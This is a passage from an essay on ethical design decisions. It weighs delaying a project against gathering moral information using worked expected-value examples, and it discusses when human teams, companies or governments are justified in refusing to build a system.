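A team can also put off the decision. MacAskill and colleagues propose estimating how long this is worth doing from the value of moral information. Such information includes any argument or experience that ought to change one's moral beliefs. If the team in the health-data example could find out which view was correct, it would choose default sharing in one case and no collection in the other. The expected value of choosing with that knowledge is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, compared with 5.2 for choosing opt-in now, so the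 knowledge is worth 4 units. If each month of delay loses patients half a unit of value, the team should be willing to wait up to eight months for the answer.

Real inquiries are less reliable, which sharply lowers their value. An inquiry that identifies the correct view 90 per cent of the time is worth 2.28 units, or about four and a half months of delay. One that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth only 0.56 units, or little more than a month. MacAskill and colleagues find a similar drop in their example of a foundation choosing between protecting people from malaria and improving conditions for hens. The foundation should be willing to spend 27 per cent of its budget to learn for certain how much the hens' welfare matters, but nothing on an inquiry that is right 70 per cent of the time.

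These figures also depend on the scale used for the control view's scores. If those scores are a tenth as large, even a perfect answer is worth only 1.12 units. And the calculation assumes that waiting produces information. If a manufacturer in 1950 had postponed its ventilators until people agreed on when a patient is dead, polio patients would have died, and doctors would have had little reason to discuss the question.

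A developer can usually delay its own product without anyone else's approval, and a regulator can delay every developer's. Either way, most of the harm from the delay falls on the people who would have benefited from the product, and they may not know it. For example, patients rarely learn that a treatment would have existed two years earlier if researchers had had more data. People whom the product would have harmed benefit from the delay, and they may not know that either. A team should therefore estimate how a delay would affect both groups before it treats waiting as the safe choice.

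Refusal ends the project instead of postponing it. Dobbe and colleagues argued in 2019 that if people still disagree after discussing a design, "the option of not designing the system should remain viable". This is an important addition to the values hierarchy, which leaves that option out. But some people will nearly always still object, and if any objection were enough, one person could block a system that would help thousands. The case for refusal should be stronger when objectors stand to lose more and when they cannot easily avoid the system. Cameras in the street, for example, are harder to avoid than an app, which a patient can ignore if she dislikes it.

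The effect of refusing also depends on who refuses. An engineer who declines to work on a project may only leave it to a less scrupulous colleague, and a company that declines may leave it to a competitor. Governments can do more. In 2021, Dobbe and colleagues mentioned that a handful of American cities had banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, partly because of concerns about surveillance and prejudice. They called it a major open question whether refusal can lead to a more just society without other forms of feedback.

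Refusing to go ahead with a design does the least harm when people already have an acceptable alternative. Dutch voters could go back to paper ballots, and a hospital that declines to share data can still treat its patients. But patients with a rare disease may have no effective treatment, and researchers may need data from many hospitals to find one. A team that refuses to collect the data owes these patients an explanation, and should reconsider if it finds a way to do the research that more people can accept.
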